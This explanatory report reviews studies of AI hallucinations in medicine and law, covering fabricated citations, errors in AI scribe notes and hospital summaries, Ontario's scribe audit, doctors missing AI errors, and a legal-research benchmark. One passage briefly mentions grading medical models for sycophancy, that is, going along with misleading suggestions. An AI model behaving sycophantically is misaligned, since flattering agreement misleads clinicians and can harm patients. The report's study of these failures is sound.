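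Language models often cite sources that do not fully support their medical answers, which makes the citations less useful for checking those answers. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (*Nature Communications*), Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 common medical questions and split the answers into individual statements. A language model then assessed whether each cited source supported the statement, and doctors reviewed a sample of its assessments. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

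Web search helped, but GPT-4o with search still made many statements that its sources didn't support. These were about 30% of all statements, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one. If unsupported statements were spread at random, a response with ten statements would contain at least one about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The actual figure was far lower, so they must be concentrated in some of the responses. Finding one bad citation in an answer is therefore a good reason to distrust the others in it.

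Kim and colleagues also had mixed results with search. With search, Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking (early 2025) improved noticeably and made the fewest errors, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved less. Kim and colleagues suggest that retrieval helps less when a model has trouble reconciling the retrieved information with what is already in its memory.

Without search, a model must produce references from memory. In a study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. The reviews contained 176 citations, of which 35 referred to publications that don't exist. Another 64 referred to real publications but contained errors, most often in the DOI, the code that identifies a paper online. The remaining 77, or 44%, were correct.

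GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. Researchers have written far more about depression, so the model had more to learn from. Doctors are more likely to ask for references about unfamiliar conditions, where the model is least reliable.

All these citation results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models store more factual knowledge and often search by default, so they probably produce fewer made-up references.

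### How a model can beat doctors and still make unsupported claims

A high score for diagnosis and a high rate of unsupported statements can both be correct, because the tests count different things.

| Test | Information given to the model | What the researchers count | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | A real case, revealed on request | Final diagnosis matches the published one | Cases |
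| Emergency patients | Hospital charts | Diagnosis correct or nearly correct | Cases |
| Omar and colleagues | A case with one invented detail | Model elaborates on the detail | Cases with a false detail |
| Wu and colleagues | A common medical question | Cited source supports the statement | Statements or whole responses |

An error rate can look very different when counted per answer rather than per statement. Suppose a system answers 100 cases, gets 83 diagnoses right, and writes 20 statements about each case. If 5% of the statements are unsupported and they occur at random, about 64 of the answers will contain at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Only 17 diagnoses are wrong, so at least 47 of those answers would have a correct diagnosis and an unsupported statement. The system's developer could truthfully report that 83% of its diagnoses are correct and 95% of its statements are supported, even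 though most of its answers contain something the reader shouldn't rely on.

Diagnosing a patient and recalling an exact detail also draw on different abilities. To make a diagnosis, a model combines many clues, and a mistake about one of them may not matter if the others point to the same disease. Models also have plenty to learn from, because textbooks and papers describe most diseases many times. But a model can't work out an exact drug dose or the title of a paper by reasoning alone.

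Grading only a model's diagnosis also misses errors in the reasoning that led to it, as rewarding only the final answer does in training. *MedOmni-45°*, by Ji, Guo and colleagues, therefore also grades medical models on whether their stated reasoning agrees with their answers and with medical facts, and on whether they are sycophantic, meaning that they go along with misleading suggestions.

Doctors make unsupported statements too, but these studies mostly don't count them. Physicians misdiagnosed 53% of the emergency cases in Microsoft's benchmark, so a hospital that rejected AI because of its hallucinations might make more wrong diagnoses. A fair comparison would require doctors to write full answers to the same questions and reviewers to check their statements the same way.

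The right measure depends on how someone uses the answer. A doctor who wants ideas about a puzzling patient can test each suggestion, so a false one wastes some time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary test. MAI-DxO's results are very encouraging for this use. If the doctor copies a dose or a reference from the answer into a treatment plan, the accuracy of that statement matters more than the system's record on diagnosis.

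Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians', according to EconoTimes. The study will test diagnosis under more realistic conditions. The researchers could learn more by also checking what the system tells patients during the conversations, since a patient may act on a false remark about a drug even if the final diagnosis is right.

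## AI-written clinical notes and record summaries

A model that writes up a consultation or summarizes a patient's record only has to report the material it is given, whereas one answering a clinical question may have to supply facts from memory. AI scribes record a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribe it and draft a note for the doctor to approve. Other tools summarize notes that staff have written. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions, lists several of these now in use, including one from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and Stanford's ChatEHR. Because each sentence can be checked against a source, researchers can count errors more precisely than in answers to clinical questions.

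### Errors sentence by sentence

One of the most detailed counts of errors in AI-written notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI tool for writing clinical notes. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) to test 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps, each on 25 transcripts. Most of the transcripts came from mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant facts the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

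The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The 450 notes had about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, or 3.8 per note compared with 0.4. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because transcripts are much longer than notes.

The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By this standard, 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single hallucination compared with a single omission, but there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

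Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicts what someone said, for example by recording "no chest pain" for a patient who reported it. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or speculated about the cause of a condition. Major hallucinations occurred most often in the plan (21%), the part of the note with the next steps for colleagues and patients. Over half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem.

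Asgari and colleagues also rated the risk from major errors as medical device makers do, by combining an error's likelihood with its possible consequences. Their scale of consequences runs from inconvenience or minor injury to the death of several patients. The ratings are judgments about what could happen, since no real patient's care depended on these notes.

### Changes to the workflow

Error rates varied greatly between configurations, even though the model stayed the same.

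| Configuration (25 notes each) | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 9 | 24 | 114 |
| List of facts extracted first | 54 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed fields, first version | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed fields, after three revisions | 3 | 0 | 54 |

Extracting a list of facts before writing the note produced six times as many hallucinations as the structured prompt. This configuration accounted for more than a quarter of the hallucinations in the study. A note written from a list repeats any mistake in the list and can't recover context the list left out.

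GPT-4 filled in a form with fixed fields, suited to a record system, instead of writing freely. With the first instructions, it hallucinated little but left out more than two major facts per note. Revised instructions required it, among other things, to note which important symptoms the patient didn't have and whether there were drug allergies. The major omissions disappeared, and hallucinations didn't increase.

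This is an impressive improvement from prompts alone. But the researchers compared versions on the same consultations, so the final prompts may work less well on new ones. Even if they work as well, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one note in nine. The overall rate of 1.47% doesn't describe any particular product, because it combines good and bad configurations, including one of the 18 in which doctors wrote the notes.

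### From sentences to whole notes

A doctor signs whole notes, and the notes in this study averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination and errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

For major hallucinations alone, the same calculation gives about 18%.

Errors are more common in some consultations than others, partly because some are harder to record. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six Canadian tools, links errors to side conversations, multiple speakers and complex conditions. Interpreters can also introduce mistakes. In the simulated consultations of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes copied 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note, including 8 and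 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting what the patient said. Such a note may be wrong about the patient even if it accurately records the interpreter's words.

A single mistake can also cause several errors in a note. If an AI scribe transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, the wrong drug may appear in the history, the medication list and the plan.

Clustering concentrates errors in fewer notes without changing their average number. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, 100 notes of 30 sentences each contain about 44 hallucinations. If these were independent, they would affect about 36 notes. If each affected note had two on average, they would affect only 22. The 36% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore probably too high at this error rate.

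*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot with real patients in which physicians reported a lower rate. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%, and considered most errors mild to moderate. Clustering may explain part of the difference from 36%, but the pilot also used a different tool, and the physicians could only report errors they noticed.

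### Ontario's audit of AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found errors in notes written by all 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for health-care providers to buy. The province's purchasing agency had given all the vendors the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals then assessed the notes.

Nine of the 20 systems made up information, including referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned and false statements such as "no masses found", which could wrongly reassure a later reader. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of two tests, and six missed them in both.

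These are shares of systems, not of notes. If every system were equally likely to hallucinate in any note, nine of 20 systems hallucinating in at least one of their two notes would imply a rate of about 26% per note (1 − √0.55). Two recordings are too few for a reliable estimate, especially as all the systems processed the same two, so a single unclear drug name could explain all 12 drug errors.

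The purchasing process gave vendors little reason to improve accuracy. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score and a presence in Ontario for 30%. The process set no minimum for accuracy, so a system could score zero on it and still win approval. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. They did have to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes.

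Guidelines called for doctors to review the notes, but the software wasn't required to make them confirm their review. The auditor recommended adding a confirmation step.

Participants in a discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group, noted that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Newer versions may well be better.

### A larger audit and its disputed totals

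In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written about 142 consultations, including recorded appointments in Britain and the United States. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to examine further. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of these 5,898, and 618 survived.

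Fewer than one in 20 of the original suspicions were therefore confirmed. Even so, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly withdrew a treatment, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. Two products failing on the same conversation is another sign that errors cluster.

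Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors Fox and colleagues found, compared with 54% to 86% in other audits. But Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the 2024 pilot. Omissions' share of errors depends on how many other errors an audit counts. For example, 15 omissions would be 75% of the total in an audit that counted 5 other errors, but 25% in one that counted 45.

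AI judges may also overlook omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to this audit, tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one flaw. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Detecting an omission requires working out what the note should have contained.

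### Summaries of hospital records

A hospital record can contain far more text than a consultation, so a summary tool must also select which text to use. In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a study on medRxiv of one such tool, Epic IP Insights, which is built into the record software of a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 706 summaries covering 445 patient encounters and used an automated detector to split them into small factual claims. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and tested it on five. In the remaining 671, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations.

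The twelve percent figure is a share of claims, so "twelve percent of the time" is misleading. The summaries averaged about 60 claims each, and the detector flagged about seven per summary. If the flagged claims were spread at random, nearly every summary would contain at least one.

The result depends heavily on the detector, which agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 claims in the five test summaries and disagreed on nine. If it disagreed with physicians equally often in the other summaries, the true rate could be as low as 9% if the disagreements were all false alarms, or as high as 15% if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are also very few for judging a detector, since errors in one summary may resemble each other. The percentage of flagged claims also doesn't show how many of them could harm a patient.

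The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Hospital notes repeat a great deal, so this doesn't mean it missed 94% of the facts. But if a severe allergy appeared only in an unused note, the tool couldn't report it. The tool also chose facts inconsistently. When the researchers regenerated 385 summaries, only 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the originals. Both versions could be accurate, but a doctor who has checked one can't rely on that check for the other.

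Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. If the detector is even roughly accurate, that confidence is misplaced.

MedAgentBrief, a tool that Stanford built for its own hospitals, produced much better results. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, it uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of a hospital stay, refine it and check it for hallucinations, and it links each statement to its source note. Eleven hospital physicians received the drafts during a ten-week pilot and used them in 57% of cases, TechTarget reports.

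Of 100 summaries rated for the study, 25% had missing information, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had made-up content. The raters saw no potential for harm in 88% and judged one summary likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the tool as safe, with rare errors. That seems fair about serious harm, but inaccuracies are hallucinations too, so at least a fifth of the summaries contained a hallucination.

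Stanford's checking step may well explain some of the difference between the two tools, but their errors were also counted differently. Stanford's figures count whole summaries that people rated, while Bodanki and colleagues ran a detector over every claim. A person reading a whole summary will probably overlook some errors that a claim-by-claim check would find.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten leading models on artificial patient records and found that they almost never invented clinical findings. Their main failure was omitting information, which suggests that a low hallucination rate is poor evidence of a complete summary. Real records are probably messier, with contradictory and outdated notes, so these results may not carry over to hospitals.

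### What counts as unsupported

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some of this range comes from differing definitions of hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict comparison with the source wrongly counts legitimate clinical inference as hallucination. Suppose a patient describes wheezing that an inhaler relieves, and the note says "probable asthma" although nobody mentioned asthma. A doctor might consider this a reasonable inference.

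The strict rule makes sense for a scribe, however, because the note is supposed to record what the doctor concluded, and a later reader would assume the doctor had diagnosed asthma. Counting inferences separately from fabrications would avoid exaggerating the error rate and still show the doctor which conclusions came from the software.

### Comparison with doctors' own notes

Doctors' notes also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people, a worse result than their best configurations produced. When they had clinicians write notes from similar transcripts, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than GPT-4 but omitted less.

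An outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes, with each pair covering the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40, against 34.6) and were more thorough, but scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

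*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) found that AI summaries of hospital stays needed less editing than physicians' own but contained more unsupported claims. Less editing therefore does not prove that a summary is more accurate, and it may partly reflect how often physicians notice unsupported claims.

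### Whether reasoning models do better

The audits of commercial tools can't show how reasoning affects factual error, because they compare finished products rather than the same model with and without reasoning. Stanford's tool runs on a reasoning model, but the pilot didn't compare it with a version without reasoning.

Asgari and colleagues' notes got much worse when they used a chain-of-thought prompt to have GPT-4 extract a list of facts, then had it write the final note from that list instead of the transcript. GPT-4 isn't a reasoning model, and a model that reasons with access to the whole transcript might do better.

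*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) tested a model on questions about patient records, with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking reduced hallucinations on questions that required one or two steps. Omissions, which in this study include declining to answer, remained the most common error. With extended thinking, the omission rate fell from 52.3% to 45.9% on one-step questions, but only from 72.5% to 71.6% on four-step questions.

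*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* measured whether summaries of hospital stays included the key facts, and reasoning models were also generally among the best there, as well as the most expensive. This is evidence that they omit fewer key facts, but a summary can include every key fact and still add a false one. Vectara's tests of news summaries give some reason to worry about false additions, since R1 added more unsupported statements than V3, although most of those statements were true.

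A model's reasoning can also misstate the patient's record. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), hallucinations and omissions were the main faults in models' written reasoning about patients. To test directly how reasoning affects clinical notes, one model could write notes on the same consultations with reasoning on and off, and doctors could check both sets against the recordings.

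## Trials of whether doctors catch AI errors

Medical rules rely on doctors to correct an AI system's errors before they affect patients. Several research groups reported in 2026 on how well doctors do this, and most found that doctors miss many errors. Experienced doctors seem to miss fewer, as do doctors who judge a case themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

### Who is responsible for an error

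The main American policy is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors. Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI, and boards should hold the physician accountable for any harm. Doctors must also still check that AI-written records are accurate. The policy places responsibility on doctors partly because medical boards have no power over software.

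A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why and be ready to defend the decision. The policy explicitly asks for a written reason only when a doctor departs from the recommendation, which may give busy doctors a small incentive to follow it.

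The federation's policies guide state boards but are not law. No later policy has replaced this one, although FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft new recommendations, especially on AI tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. In *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a talk to health regulators, the lawyer Sherman (2026) said the group's report is due in April 2027 and warned that whoever signs an AI-drafted note bears the professional risk for its contents.

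In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, adopted policies that similarly call for physician oversight wherever AI affects decisions about care or insurance coverage (Physicians Practice, 2026, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*). In October it published a framework on how different parties should share responsibility when clinical AI fails (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA can't discipline anyone, but its framework could influence how much of the blame hospitals and software companies bear.

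### What wrong advice does to a diagnosis

In April 2026, *NEJM AI* published a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues that tested how doctors respond to wrong advice. The details and scores below come from the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

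Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors then graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded whether the physician's first choice of diagnosis was right.

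| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they differ from the simple gaps between the averages. Both are far too large to attribute to chance.

The second group's averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If these physicians did as well on those cases as the other group, they got about 90.5% of them right. They must have got about 62% of the other three right to average 76.1% overall. On that assumption, a planted error reduced correct diagnoses by about 29 per 100 cases, but most physicians still reached the right diagnosis. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from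 the publisher of *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The effect on those who consulted it was presumably larger.

The trial had no group that worked without AI. Flawed advice could mislead the physicians who got it, and they also lacked the correct advice that the other group had. The trial therefore can't show how much worse a doctor does with flawed advice than with none.

The trial also can't show whether the AI literacy training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter on medical AI, reports that the training made no difference to automation bias in this trial, but untrained physicians might have done even worse. We can safely conclude only that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to automation bias.

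### Which errors reviewers notice

A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 measured error detection more directly than the Qazi trial, in which a physician could have noticed an error and still been unsure of the right diagnosis. According to Ashoo's summary, junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters using medical information that GPT-4o had generated. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none.

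The doctors in this study were no better at catching AI errors when the clinical stakes were higher. They either didn't slow down when a mistake could be dangerous or gained nothing by it, which weakens one possible argument for relying on quick reviews. The participants were junior, so senior doctors might well do better.

A trial with real patients had more mixed results. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, medRxiv, October 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to two groups. Doctors assembled one group's discharge documents from a standard template. For the other group, they edited drafts by an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI-drafted documents.

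The model added 22 statements that the patient's chart didn't support, and the doctors removed 18 of them. It also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only 6. For example, "MS" in a heart patient's chart may stand for mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), but a model could expand it to "multiple sclerosis".

A doctor who has just seen the patient can tell that an added statement never came up. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it appears where the doctor expects a medical term. Some of the doctors may also have noticed a wrong expansion and thought it too minor to fix.

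Of the 44 errors, 20 went uncorrected, or about one for every three AI-drafted documents. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the final records for physicians. That is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of such errors could still be about one in 20. The AI drafts also did not improve families' understanding of the documents, which was the trial's main outcome.

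The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. A hospital that counted edits would have concluded that review was working, even though most of the wrong abbreviations got through. Sherman recommends recording what the tool produced and what the person changed. That would help, but somebody also has to compare the final text with the chart, because an error the doctor missed looks the same in both versions.

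At the average hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues measured for GPT-4, 100 notes of 30 sentences each would contain about 44 hallucinations. Reviewers who caught 15.8% of them would leave about 37 in the notes, while reviewers who caught 82%, as the emergency doctors did with unsupported additions, would leave about 8.

Human checking has worked well for speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people corrected the software's notes. Speech recognition software tends to replace a word with one that makes no sense in context, which a reader notices. A language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence around them, so checking is less likely to work as well on AI-drafted notes. Omissions may be particularly hard for people to find, as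 they are for AI judges.

Careful checking also takes time. In simulations described in the same review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which adds up to an hour and a half for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished the summaries about a minute sooner on average than those who wrote from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. They took longer on the referrals. If proper checking takes about as long as writing, doctors who want to save time will be tempted to skim.

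Ashoo makes a similar argument about AI answers to clinical questions. A doctor can follow a citation to check whether the source contains the claim. Judging whether the model has interpreted the source correctly takes more work, because the doctor has to know the study's limitations and which patients it excluded. The hardest step is judging whether the conclusion follows from all of the evidence and suits the patient. A doctor who does all this has reconstructed the whole argument and may question whether the AI was useful.

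That objection is weaker when the AI suggests a diagnosis the doctor hadn't thought of, since testing a suggestion is often easier than coming up with it. It is stronger when the tool summarizes a long hospital record, because the doctor uses the summary to avoid reading the record.

### Experience

Dratsch and colleagues studied the same problem in radiology in 2023. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

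In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as preliminary evidence that needs confirming. In a real screening program, a radiologist might have earlier images and a colleague's opinion.

More recent research on language models found a similar pattern. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language.

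The AI's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when its advice was right and reduced their accuracy by about 21% when its advice was wrong. If the two figures are on the same scale, laypeople benefit on balance only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21/34). Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

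Xuhai Xu, the lead researcher, attributes the difference to experts' ability to test an explanation against what they already know, whereas for beginners the explanation becomes part of the evidence. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) had results that fit this account in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed the errors.

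Physicians resisted bad advice about skin conditions but not the bad advice in the Qazi trial, possibly because a doctor can compare advice about a rash with the picture of it, and primary care physicians see many rashes. A written case with several plausible diagnoses doesn't allow such a direct check. The two groups of physicians may also have differed in experience. Neither study tested these explanations, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its senior doctors will resist wrong advice in general.

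### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

The skin study also varied when people saw the AI's recommendation, and those who saw it before making their own judgement were more likely to defer to it. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians did this too, and deferred particularly strongly when the AI's explanation came first. Software designers could therefore reduce automation bias without improving the model, by asking for the doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's.

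This is easy to arrange when a doctor consults an AI system about a diagnosis. With an AI scribe it happens to some extent anyway, because the doctor has taken part in the consultation before the draft appears. That may be why the emergency doctors removed most of the unsupported additions. The approach doesn't work for a summary of a record the doctor hasn't read.

Making doctors more independent has a drawback when the AI is right. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it evidently failed to benefit from much of its good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly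 improved physicians' performance.

In the emergency cases in Microsoft's diagnosis study, a doctor who always overruled MAI-DxO would have made far more mistakes than one who always accepted its diagnosis. Doctors therefore need some information about which advice is likely to be wrong, so that they know when to doubt it.

### A cue about accuracy

Qazi and colleagues tried to supply that information in a second trial, reported in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians advice from GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. Some of the physicians also saw a cue, drawn from three models of different families, about how accurate the advice was likely to be. The cue raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

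That is a substantial gain, about half the size of the loss that planted errors caused in the first trial. The two trials used different models and physicians, so the cue would not necessarily have recovered half of that loss. Still, a cue is much easier to provide than years of clinical experience, and it doesn't require doctors to distrust everything.

A cue of this kind can help by directing attention. Suppose the advice is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the cue flags 7 of those and 9 of the other 90. The doctor then has 16 cases to examine closely, which is feasible, while examining all 100 that way may not be. The advice is also wrong in 3 of the 84 unflagged cases, and a doctor reassured by the lack of a warning may be less likely to notice those errors than without the cue.

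Answers from models in different families are less likely to share a mistake than two answers from the same model. But developers train these models on much of the same text, so they can all be wrong about the same fact. A cue from the models also doesn't help with an omission unless they are given the complete record.

### From trials to hospitals

Most randomized trials of AI diagnostic support have used written cases, as the *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* study points out. Participants can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose an error. But they had 12.5 minutes per case in the first Qazi trial, with no patients waiting, and they probably knew that researchers would grade their answers. Doctors could therefore catch either more or fewer errors in practice than in these trials, and nobody has measured which differences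 matter more.

That trial also had planted errors in half of its cases, a much higher rate than a good product should have. If each error did as much damage as in the trial, wrong advice in one case in 20 would reduce correct diagnoses by between one and two per 100 cases. Wrong advice in one case in five, the rate of wrong diagnoses by MAI-DxO on the emergency cases, would reduce them by about six.

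However, the damage per error may rise as models improve, because doctors who rarely come across errors have less reason to look for them and may catch a smaller share. Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones. Researchers can plant an error in an easy case where the doctor knows the answer, but models are more likely to make errors in difficult cases, where the doctor may be unsure too.

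The samples were small. In the first Qazi trial, 22 physicians per group were enough to detect a large effect, but they all worked on the same six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. Subtler or more obvious errors could have produced a very different result. The discharge trial included 22 errors of each type, all from one hospital department and one model.

Two of the studies used GPT-4o, which was over two years old by the autumn of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so doctors would have fewer to catch. But the studies measured how people respond to a plausible false statement, and the false statements a better model still makes aren't obviously easier to recognize.

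A trial in ordinary care found no sign that doctors were copying from an AI system. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who didn't. A program used to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in the history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans that the physicians recorded.

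The researchers call this compelling evidence that the physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's output. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a few copied errors among many notes. The notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot's suggestions, including the helpful ones.

Long use of AI could weaken doctors' ability to catch its errors. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI assistance became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real and extends to diagnosis, doctors will gradually become worse at forming the independent judgement that helps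 them notice when the AI is wrong.

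## Tests of AI legal research tools

Lawyers have an advantage over doctors in checking an AI system's answer because the law is published. A research tool can link each claim to a case or statute that the lawyer can open. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, both sell tools that do this. The software searches the company's database for relevant documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. In 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that this kind of retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

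### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in spring 2024 and published the results in a journal in 2025. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the tests, so they couldn't choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
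| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels counts as theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular court's opinion |

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research (a Thomson Reuters product) search cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents. They instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer and may have raised its hallucination rate.

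The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any false information. If an answer was correct, they checked whether it was grounded, meaning that the documents it cited supported its key claims.

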